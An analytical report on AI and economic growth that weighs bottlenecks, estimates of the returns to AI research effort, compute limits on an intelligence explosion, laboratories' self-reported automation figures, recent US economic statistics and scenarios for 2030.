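Software is a good place to look for weak links because AI is very good at writing code, but people still do much of the work around it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but raised releases, the finished versions made available to users, by only 30 percent. Downloads didn't rise to match. In a July 2026 study, He and colleagues report that pull requests, which are proposals to change a shared body of code, doubled. Pull requests also measure activity, and someone still has to review them.

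The first set of numbers fits the weak-links formula surprisingly well. If AI multiplies coding output by 2.8 and everything else stays the same, then at an elasticity of 0.5, releases rise by 30 percent when coding makes up about 36 percent of the work behind a release. That share is plausible, since the work also includes deciding what to build, testing it and dealing with users. The fit isn't proof, because 180 percent was the largest increase in activity and other explanations could fit as well. For example, some of the extra code may have been less valuable. And if nobody downloads the extra releases, users' attention may be the bottleneck, which better coding can't increase.

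Conflict inside companies may also hold progress back. In One Useful Thing's *The Organizational AI Gap*, the management professor Ethan Mollick writes that executives tell him the same story at almost every company that has adopted AI aggressively. A few teams of two or three people have become 10 to 100 times more productive than a year earlier, but the company as a whole has not had a similar boom. The small teams finish projects that used to take dozens of people months, then come into conflict with the legal, marketing and sales departments. Mollick blames office politics, but also the design of AI products. He argues that a company that gives 10,000 people a powerful AI each gets 10,000 private accounts and no advantage as an organisation. These are executives' impressions rather than measurements, and people tend to remember the most spectacular team. But they match the pattern in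 software, where the gains are large on individual tasks and small for the finished product.

### Could investment, reorganisation and robots remove the limits?

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that the two groups disagree about AI and growth largely because of weak links, which economists treat as serious constraints. Optimists can reply that a bottleneck rarely stays the same once it becomes the most valuable thing to fix.

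If AI made research ideas almost free, laboratories would become the scarce input, and investors would earn a great deal by building more of them. The earlier example of free cognitive labour shows how much expanding the scarce inputs could matter. At an elasticity of 0.5, output rises by 50 percent if nothing else changes. If all the former desk workers move into the remaining jobs and do them as well as the people already there, the workforce in those jobs doubles and the total gain in output is 100 percent. If investors then expand buildings and machines in proportion to output, the total gain is 300 percent. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, the three gains are 19, 48 and 169 percent.

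If the whole change, including the new investment, took ten years, the economy would grow by about 10 to 15 percent a year. That is at most half of the explosive rate, and the extra growth would stop once the change was complete. Growing even that fast would require a very smooth transition. An accountant needs more than a month to become a good electrician, and more money can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

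Companies can also reorganise, or lose business to new ones that never had the old structure. Infobae reports that Microsoft offered voluntary departures to 60,000 employees, a quarter of its staff, while its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that those who stayed would direct AI agents. This is much faster than factories were rebuilt for electricity. But it is evidence only that a large company will try to reorganise quickly, and a software company can change far more easily than a hospital.

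If AI did all the thinking and robots took over most of the physical work, the share of tasks left to people could fall from 50 percent to 10 or even 1 percent, at which point the gains in the first table become enormous. Top-level AI would help design the robots, but factories would still have to build millions of them. Today's robots can sort parts on a production line but are far from being able to rewire an old house.

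How quickly the remaining tasks are automated may matter more than whether some are left. Bazzichi and colleagues describe a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's figures allow an estimate of the required speed. In American business, the share of tasks that still need people has been shrinking by about 1.7 percent a year. At an elasticity of 0.3, growth of 30 percent a year would require that share to shrink by about 17 percent a year, which is about ten times the historical rate and four times the computer industry's rate. The share would then fall from 19 percent of tasks to 1 percent in about 16 years, compared with more than 170 years at the historical rate.

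Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) finds much of a talk by Jones sensible but predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 9.6 percent in the faster of the two simulations. The blogger thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine, so the two could agree on every formula here and still get different results. Past automation supports Jones's view, since no industry has come near the speed required. But engineers had to design a new machine for every task, whereas a single top-level model could take on thousands of desk jobs as soon as companies let it. A burst of very fast automation is therefore plausible for office work, but in the physical half of the economy it would require robots that don't yet exist.

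## Could AI research speed itself up into an explosion?

AI research could speed itself up into an explosion, but the evidence doesn't yet show that it would. AI systems already help build their successors, so a feedback loop exists. An explosion would require the loop to be strong enough that each improvement brings the next one sooner, and published estimates of its strength fall both above and below that level.

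In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good's argument assumes that each machine goes on to design the next. But this repetition alone doesn't guarantee an explosion. If the first machine took a year to design a successor that was 10 percent better, and the successor took two years to find the next 10 percent, progress would slow down even though the loop continued.

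The modern version of the idea requires only a machine that can do AI research, not one that surpasses everyone at everything. Chan and colleagues focus on software improvements, such as better algorithms and training data. A company can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years to design and manufacture.

People often call the loop "recursive self-improvement" but disagree on what counts. According to METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), some writers use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback that needs no human help or makes growth faster than exponential. In the loosest sense it has been happening for years, so an announcement that it has begun is weak evidence that an explosion is coming.

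### When does the loop accelerate?

The idea-production equation used earlier relates the growth of technology, A, to the number of researchers, L. For AI research, let A be the quality of AI software. If AI does all the research, L depends on A, because better software lets the same computers do the work of more researchers. Suppose that software twice as good supports twice as many of them, so that L = k × A for some constant k. The growth rate of A is then:

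g = c × L^l / A^b = c × k^l × A^(l−b)

Researchers usually compare l and b using the ratio r = l/b, which they call the returns to research effort. When r is above 1, growth speeds up as the software improves, because each improvement expands the workforce by more than enough to offset the easy ideas it uses up. When r is exactly 1, growth continues at a steady rate, and when r is below 1, it slows down.

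We can't tell from other fields what r should be in AI. The earlier figures for the whole US economy, with l = 1 and b = 3, give an r of one third. The figures for computer chips, with b = 0.2, give an r of 5, but they include spending on equipment as research effort, so they don't show what extra researchers could do alone.

Setting L = k × A is safest when software improves by becoming cheaper to run, since halving the cost of an AI researcher doubles the number a company can run. If the software becomes more capable instead, someone has to decide how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers also rises in proportion to A in this case, but they call this assumption potentially questionable.

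They then work through an example with l = 1.40 and b = 1.01. The table compares it with a less favourable case, with l = 0.7 and b = 1. Both start from their estimate that software improvements alone now double training efficiency every 4.5 months.

| | l = 1.40, b = 1.01 | l = 0.70, b = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort, r | 1.39 | 0.70 |
| Each doubling compared with the one before | Takes 76% as long | Takes 123% as long |
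| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 10 months |
| Ninth doubling | 16 days | 24 months |
| Total time for nine doublings | 17 months | 9 years |
| Pace of progress afterwards | 11 times today's | A seventh of today's |

In the first case, progress becomes more than ten times as fast as today within about 17 months. Two months later, under the equation, the software would become infinitely good, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually drop below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

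The second case leaves out what happens when automation begins. If full automation also multiplied the research workforce by 100 at the outset, then with l = 0.7, progress would start at 25 times today's pace and take about 19 months to slow to normal. The first six months would bring nearly four years of progress. So an r below 1 rules out a self-sustaining explosion, but it allows a burst that many people would call an explosion while living through it. The equation ignores the possibility that the new researchers would have to share a fixed supply of computers for their experiments, which would make the burst much weaker.

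### How well does anyone know r?

Chan and colleagues set l and b by averaging the central estimates for three fields of AI from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which Ho and Whitfill (2025) wrote for Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a measure of research effort. They compared growth in that number with improvements in software efficiency, meaning how little compute an algorithm needs to reach a given performance.

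Others have made similar estimates. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli collected the published estimates and added his own, which he based mainly on the cost of running models rather than training them.

| What the estimate covers | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
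| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Reinforcement learning | About 1.2 | 0.38 to 2.71 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Several areas of software | None given | 1 to 4 | Forethought |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Earlier study cited by Tadepalli |
| Recent AI models, mainly running costs | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Tadepalli |

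Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values above and below 1. The language-model row is the most relevant and the most favourable to an explosion. Its range understates the uncertainty because it assumes the measurements measure what they appear to.

There are good reasons to doubt that. Ho and Whitfill point out that language models often use residual connections, which owe a lot to work in computer vision, so papers on language leave out some of the research that improved these models. They also assumed that software had improved at a constant rate, though they consider the evidence for this quite weak. Correcting the first problem could raise r, because if research effort grew more slowly in the wider field than in the part they counted, the same progress came from a smaller increase in effort.

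A larger problem could make these estimates too high instead. AI companies were rapidly buying more compute during the years the estimates cover, and some software improvements only work well at large scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, gives much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. Crediting such gains to researchers alone overestimates what they could achieve with a fixed supply of chips.

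The high value of l may result from this. An l of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although duplicated work would normally keep l at 1 or below. This suggests that something else was helping the researchers, and growing compute is the obvious candidate. Lowering l alone doesn't refute the forecast of an explosion. If r stays at 1.39 but l is 1, progress becomes ten times as fast after 23 months instead of 17.

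Ho and Whitfill tried to account for compute in a second estimate, using data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. They guessed that compute takes about two-thirds of a company's research budget. With that weighting, total research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, while algorithms became three times as efficient each year. That gives an r of about 0.96, slightly below the threshold, even without considering what happens when compute stops growing.

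### Experiments need scarce compute

An AI researcher with an idea for a better training method still has to train models to test it. If a company has a million such researchers but no extra chips for experiments, most of them will have to wait to run theirs.

Ho and Whitfill show that if compute contributes two-thirds of research effort and stays fixed, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by only 26 percent. This would cut every estimate of r to a third of its value. Their central estimate for language models would fall from 1.89 to 0.63, with only the very top of its range still above 1.

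How much the shortage would slow progress depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses a formula in which the two can replace each other fairly well, though not completely. In that formula, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers speeds up software progress by at most about 30-fold, which is still fast enough to fit a year's progress into about 12 days.

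Less favourable inputs give a much lower limit. The 30-fold figure is based on compute contributing about half of research effort and an elasticity of substitution of 0.83. If compute contributes two-thirds, the limit falls to about eightfold. If the elasticity is also 0.5, even unlimited genius would speed up research only 1.5-fold.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They fitted two versions of the model, and Tadepalli reports that the results range from finding that researchers can replace compute to finding that the two have to grow together. Such a wide range isn't surprising with only four companies and 11 years of data.

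Which of these possibilities occurs depends, according to Chan and colleagues, on how large experiments must be to be useful. If companies can test ideas on small models and trust the results, researchers can do a lot with a fixed supply of chips. But if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the available data suggest that better software alone can't produce an explosion. More efficient algorithms don't remove this obstacle, because they increase the effective size of the main training run as much as they reduce the computing power that experiments need.

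Scaling laws show that small experiments can predict some results at larger scales, which makes an explosion more likely. But the transformer's weaker performance in small runs suggests that other results don't carry over. Better researchers might learn to predict more from small tests, find methods that need fewer of them, or make progress by reasoning alone. It is hard to know how far they could get, because no company has had millions of excellent researchers working with a fixed supply of chips.

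Ho and Whitfill want controlled experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. They admit that testing whether a discovery works at the largest scale would cost as much as a frontier training run, so only a few companies could do it.

Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that, after 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress. A shortage would affect AI research less than biology, because an AI agent can change a training program, run it and quickly see whether the result improved, while a biologist may wait months for a noisy answer.

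### How short can a round get?

A large training run can take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' example, the third doubling takes less than three months, and the ninth takes 16 days. To keep that pace, companies would have to shorten their training runs drastically, achieve several doublings in each run, or keep improving a model after its main training.

Ord argues that most models of an explosion understate the importance of the generation time, which is the time needed to go once around the loop. His clearest example comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI systems doing research double the speed of computers in two years. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, so the systems would go around the loop infinitely many times within that period.

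If rounds can't be shorter than some minimum length, only finitely many fit before any given date, so progress can't become infinite by then, however much each round achieves. Progress could still be extremely fast, but each round would have to achieve a great deal. To sustain ten times today's pace, a company would have to make its software about 100 times as good in each three-month round, or about five times as good in each one-month round.

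This is a serious problem for the most dramatic forecasts. A company can rewrite the software around a model in minutes, but Ord expects such quick improvements to run out unless someone also changes the model. Chan and colleagues suggest shortening the rounds through repeated post-training and more efficient training runs, but they don't know how much either could help.

Ord thinks progress could speed up as machines replaced people in the loop, then settle at a much higher rate once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, and finally slow as the software approached a limit. Genewein and colleagues also expect an S-shaped curve, but say nobody knows where it would begin to flatten.

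We couldn't tell from a few months of data which phase we were in. Ord shows that a measure of AI ability could grow by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next, 30 percent the month after and so on forever without reaching infinity, even though it would look as if it were heading there. That might not be much comfort, since a tenfold speedup would already fit a decade of progress into every year.

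### Automating more tasks and running more copies

Until AI can do all of AI research, people will have to do the rest, and their work could limit how fast the research goes. Chan and colleagues point out that Tom Davidson's model, in which fast enough automation overcomes such bottlenecks, covers hardware research as well as software. Nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow the others.

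Tadepalli tries to fill part of this gap by modeling AI research as a large collection of tasks. AI can improve by becoming able to do more of the tasks, which he calls capability, or by doing its existing tasks with less compute, which he calls efficiency. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

If AI becomes more efficient but not more capable, a company can run more copies of it, but the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. More capable AI can take over those tasks, but without efficiency gains the same computers have to cover more tasks, so each task gets fewer copies.

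He measures capability by combining METR's time horizon with data on how long people need for METR's tasks. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. If people were doing half of all AI research, one doubling would cut their share to 20 percent, and a second to 8 percent.

The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, but he attributes less than half of its growth to better software. With fixed compute, a doubling would therefore take about nine months. Even so, his central estimate of the returns on capability is 3.45, far above the threshold of 1.

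Efficiency is much closer to the threshold. Tadepalli estimates that the compute needed for a fixed task falls about 2.5-fold a year while the research staff of leading companies grows about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07. This result depends heavily on how he combines four estimates of efficiency. The most direct estimate, based on the cost of running models on difficult science questions, would alone give 1.36, but it relies on few models over a short period.

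He then ran the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible inputs. Both conditions for an explosion held in 49 percent of the runs. In another 37 percent, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't. As Tadepalli stresses, this doesn't mean an explosion has a 49 percent chance of happening, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence, and that evidence comes from past AI development. His more useful finding is that the result depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did.

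His confidence about capability is harder to accept. The model sorts research tasks only by how long they take a person, and it counts tasks of a given length as automated once AI can do half of them. Designing a useful evaluation may take a researcher only a few days, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. If some short tasks need judgement that models lack, a longer time horizon on software tasks won't automate them. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so a company could meet both of Tadepalli's conditions and still run short of chips.

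### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and 20 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, including some with researchers who considered the risk severe.

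Researchers mentioned compute as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. In 15 interviews, they distinguished between having good ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them said that AI can easily produce many ideas but has to recognise the few good ones. A doctoral student added that experts with decades of experience also struggle with this.

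Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers have watched sceptical predictions fail first-hand, and they know about work that outsiders haven't seen. But they also chose to join companies trying to build such systems, and those companies benefit when investors believe the systems are near. Neither group's opinion should count for much without the reasons behind it.

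The sample isn't representative either. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found some of them by searching for papers about recursive self-improvement. The interviews also predate most of 2026's progress. Some interviewees named success in mathematics competitions and the discovery of new algorithms as milestones. AI has since gone beyond competitions and helped solve open mathematical problems, so some of the doubters may have changed their minds.

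### What the laboratories have measured

The laboratories' figures, most of them self-reported, show that AI does a growing share of their research work, but not whether r is above 1.

| Measurement | Who made it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025 | Anthropic | Code varies in importance, and writing it is only part of research |
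| Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March | Anthropic | A person still supervised, and Anthropic hasn't published the ratings of individual tasks |
| Agents completed 35% of OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks without help in October 2026, up from 13% in March | OpenAI | The tasks came from OpenAI's own work, so outsiders can't repeat the test |
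| AI progress at Anthropic became roughly twice as fast, mostly because of AI | METR | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

The first figure is the least useful for judging speed, although it sounds the most impressive. If writing code takes 40 percent of researchers' time and AI makes it instant, their work becomes at most 1.7 times as fast. The 26 percent figure is better because it covers the whole research process. Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories and weighted each by the staff time spent on it. Its own models made the ratings, as the company notes in its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development.

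METR's estimate comes closest to measuring the quantity that matters, and it is the only one in the table from an outside organisation. It suggests that AI has made a real difference to the pace of research, but a single speedup is compatible with either value of r. A company's progress could double in speed and then stay at that pace, which would be a large gain but not an explosion. METR could show that the loop was accelerating by itself only if the pace kept rising while the company's compute and human staff stayed the same, and Anthropic has been adding both.

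OpenAI announced in a September 2026 post on research acceleration that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that does well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. Such a system can speed up research a great deal, but people still have to decide what is worth trying. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 also fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

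The same month, Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat. The October figures weaken his argument, though a 35 percent success rate still leaves most of the work to people. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will build up as companies add more agents, and that progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

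The most careful overall analysis is a July 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham, Parker Whitfill and seven other economists. They ask when AI could keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in human labour or training compute. Chan and colleagues summarise the answer as not yet, but add that gains from newer systems are probably getting close to that point. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly says of a system that could design its own successor, "We are not there yet".

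In the METR note about their paper, Cunningham and Whitfill call their numbers "very loose" and a first draft. They list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data and compute, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Whitfill also co-wrote the estimates of r and the study of compute bottlenecks, so the agreement among these papers is less independent than it looks.

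Cunningham and Whitfill think the most uncertain link is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. Companies could help measure this by reporting how they each divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. Chan and colleagues say a good estimate of r requires this information, but public reporting on such indicators is still incomplete.

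## What do the economy and science show so far?

The US economy grew fast in the third quarter of 2026, and AI companies' sales are growing much faster. But official statistics don't yet show a clear effect of AI on productivity or total employment. The biggest visible change is in mathematics. These figures fit both the added-workforce view and the acceleration view, because an AI boom of either kind would look small at the start.

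### Output and productivity

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent from July to September, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That was nearly twice the previous quarter's rate and above the agency's first estimate of 3.4 percent. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to consumer spending, software and the building of AI data centres.

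This growth doesn't show that AI has made anyone more productive. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if its computers never do anything useful. The revision to investment also came mainly from new data on software prices, according to the Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). If software prices rose less than statisticians had thought, the same spending bought more software, so measured output goes up even though nobody did anything differently. The strong quarter was probably real, though, since a separate measure that adds up incomes grew by 4.4 percent.

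Quarterly GDP growth is too erratic for one good quarter to mean much. It was only 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.5 percent, and the agency later raised the figure to 2.2 percent.

Productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better measure. It grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), because output rose by 3.7 percent while hours rose by only 0.1 percent. Over the whole year, it grew by 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the average of 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, three years before ChatGPT, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and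 2019. The upward revision to GDP came after these figures and might add about 0.3 percentage points to the year's productivity growth, which still wouldn't stand out.

Workers' share of business output fell to 53 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947. The new low is weak evidence that AI is taking over people's tasks. We would expect automation to lower the share, but it had already been falling for decades before language models existed.

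### How much companies use AI

The Census Bureau regularly asks American businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the answers up to October 2026. Among companies with at least 250 employees, 40.7 percent had used AI, compared with 23.8 percent of those with 20 to 49.

In September 2025, the figure for the largest companies was about 13 percent. Most of the apparent tripling since then may come from a change in the survey question. In November 2025, the Bureau switched from asking about AI in producing goods or services to asking about AI in any business function. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of all firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months when the question stayed the same.

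A company counts as an AI user even if only one employee uses a chatbot once. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. That is less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week, so even if AI doubled what they got done in those hours, their total output would rise by less than 4 percent.

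In a survey from early 2026 or before, nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. For the next three, they predicted that it would raise productivity by 1.4 percent in total and cut employment by 0.7 percent. AI agents have improved a lot since the survey, so the executives may be underestimating its effects. They are also better placed to judge their own firms than an entire technology.

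McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) also found that AI use grew without a larger share of firms reporting an effect on profit. Among firms with revenue above $1 billion, 40 percent were putting AI agents into wide use, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. This figure doesn't measure the size of the effects, so it could stay flat while successful firms' gains grow. Competition can also hide a productivity gain. If every accounting firm does its work more cheaply and cuts its prices, customers benefit and no firm's profit rises.

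The AI companies' own sales have grown very fast. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that it was near $70 billion. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. These figures project recent sales over a full year, so they exceed what either company has earned in any year.

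Together, the two companies' sales would equal about 0.4 percent of US GDP, and many of their customers are abroad. Customers are willing to pay for AI, which is better evidence of its usefulness than a benchmark. But revenue doesn't measure how much they gain, since some are only experimenting and others get far more from AI than they pay for it. If sales tripled each year for two more years, they would reach nearly 4 percent of today's US GDP. An industry of that size should be much easier to see in national statistics.

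### Young workers

The best evidence that AI affects jobs concerns people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The paper's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, and other data are consistent with that. Layoffs held steady in September and job openings rose to 7.5 million, according to the government survey covered in the Tribune's article.

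A large job loss in a small group can be hard to see in national figures. Suppose the affected young people held 2 percent of all jobs. If 19 percent of those jobs vanished and nobody who lost one found other work, total employment would fall by only about 0.4 percent.

It's harder to say that AI caused the gap. Young people's problems in exposed occupations are what we would expect if AI is good at the simple tasks companies give to beginners. But many of these occupations are in technology and finance, which also respond strongly to interest rates. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) reports that many economists blame high interest rates for rising unemployment among graduates, and suspect that some companies blamed AI for layoffs to cover up bad management. Comparing groups isn't enough to identify the cause, because the gap could widen either when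 exposed jobs shrink or when other jobs grow.

If AI is the cause, the pattern is bad for the young people concerned, but it is little evidence for or against an explosion, because an added workforce would also compete with the least experienced people first.

### Mathematics and an enzyme

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. An unreleased model produced them, and OpenAI claims the same model solved a Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Next Web reports that the manuscripts include a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem.

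Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A proof that passes is almost certainly valid. But somebody still has to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the one in the paper, and no program can determine whether the theorem is interesting. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Checking those will take a long time. If each result took a specialist a month, 100 results would take more than eight years of work.

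If a mathematician writes two papers a year, the 722 manuscripts equal a year's work for about 360 people, which is a modest addition to a field with many thousands of researchers. But specialists had failed to solve some of the problems for decades, so the manuscripts look more like a change in the pace of research. The release also includes a new AI result on where the Riemann zeta function can't equal zero. Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, if correct, covers a much larger region and may already have made that result obsolete.

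However, mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because its proofs can be checked and it needs no laboratory work. New theorems also rarely raise GDP within a few years, so even a tenfold increase in the pace of mathematics might not show up in economic statistics this decade.

An example from biology is weaker. Reuters reported on September 23 that, according to Anthropic, Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. But the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* reports that a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

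How much credit Claude deserves depends on what it added to those findings. If the group had already done most of the work, Claude may have saved it a few months. If Claude found something the group had missed in four years of study, it made a real contribution, as a good new colleague might. Neither case suggests that biology as a whole is moving faster. Such claims are also hard for outsiders to judge, because a model gets a lot of information from the person asking the question, and only the full record of the conversation would show who had which idea.

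### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) work out what different assumptions about AI would mean for the American economy in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. They wrote the paper for the Anthropic Institute, so an AI company paid for it, though Jones is also among the economists who have done the most to explain why growth might stay modest. They call the scenarios illustrations and don't assign them probabilities.

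The model treats the economy as a huge collection of tasks. AI affects only cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, which employ 62 percent of American workers. To a first approximation, it raises the economy's productivity by:

0.6 × m × d × a

Workers' share of income before AI was 0.6. AI can affect a share m of the economy's tasks, and people use it for a share d of that work. The gain on each task, a, is measured as a natural logarithm, so 0.45 means 57 percent more output for the same cost.

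| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work uses AI (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All tasks done with AI (m × d) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on each | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| GDP growth in a year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
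| Workers' share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Without AI, GDP would grow by 2 percent a year, so the modest scenario adds less than half a percentage point. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. It does 90 percent of its tasks without a person and creates no new tasks for people. In the modest scenario, AI does half of its tasks without a person, and one new human task appears for every two it automates.

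GDP rises by more than productivity because companies respond to AI by building more machines and computers. In the extreme scenario, the stock of capital ends up 56 percent larger than it would have been without AI. Pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5 percent lower, while other workers earn 34 percent more because their labour has become comparatively scarce.

### Which assumption drives the gap?

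The difference between 2.4 and 15.4 percent growth comes mostly from how much work AI does, which depends on its abilities and adoption. The table starts with the extreme scenario and replaces some of its assumptions with those of the modest one. It uses the paper's formulas but leaves out unemployment, so its starting figure is higher than the published 32 percent.

| Extreme scenario, with these modest assumptions | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI |
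|---|---|
| None | 43% higher |
| Smaller productivity gain on each task | 31% higher |
| Less automation and more new human tasks | 24% higher |
| AI can affect only 20% of tasks | 14% higher |
| People use AI for only 20% of the work it can affect | 12% higher |
| AI can affect 20% of tasks, and people use it for 20% of that work | 4% higher |

Slow adoption alone would remove nearly three-quarters of the gain, even if AI were as capable as in the extreme scenario. Korinek told Michigan Public that amazing AI has no economic impact "if nobody uses it" (*A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the*, 2026).

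Faster research contributes surprisingly little in the extreme scenario, where the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than without AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI doesn't change the share of GDP spent on research, so when GDP is about a third higher, the research budget is too. Their estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find is nearly the same as in the earlier worked examples. It implies that the larger budget would eventually make technology about 10 percent better, but most of that gain takes decades to arrive.

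The assumption that AI helps research only as much as it helps the economy in general is hard to reconcile with companies that could run millions of AI researchers. Tripling research effort, as in the earlier examples, would eventually improve technology by more than 40 percent instead of 10 percent. The model also leaves out the possibility that new ideas improve AI itself. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge this and say their estimate of the effect on innovation is probably too low. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that more than one outside reviewer made the same criticism.

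The extreme scenario's 15 percent growth comes from AI rapidly taking over work that people already do. Growth would slow once AI had taken over most cognitive tasks, unless robots then did the same for physical work, so even this scenario falls short of the explosion that the acceleration view predicts. Anthropic says the scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. But the model includes self-improvement only through an assumption about how good AI is by 2030, so its results are not evidence of whether self-improvement will happen.

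### What economists and the public expect

Chivers reports a survey in which economists, technology workers and professional forecasters expected AI to become much more capable by 2030. They thought that if AI advanced at the fastest pace they considered, economic growth could reach levels not seen since the Second World War, while a smaller share of people would have or look for jobs. They didn't necessarily expect that pace. But many economists had been sceptical about effects on employment, so the survey suggests that the profession is taking large changes more seriously.

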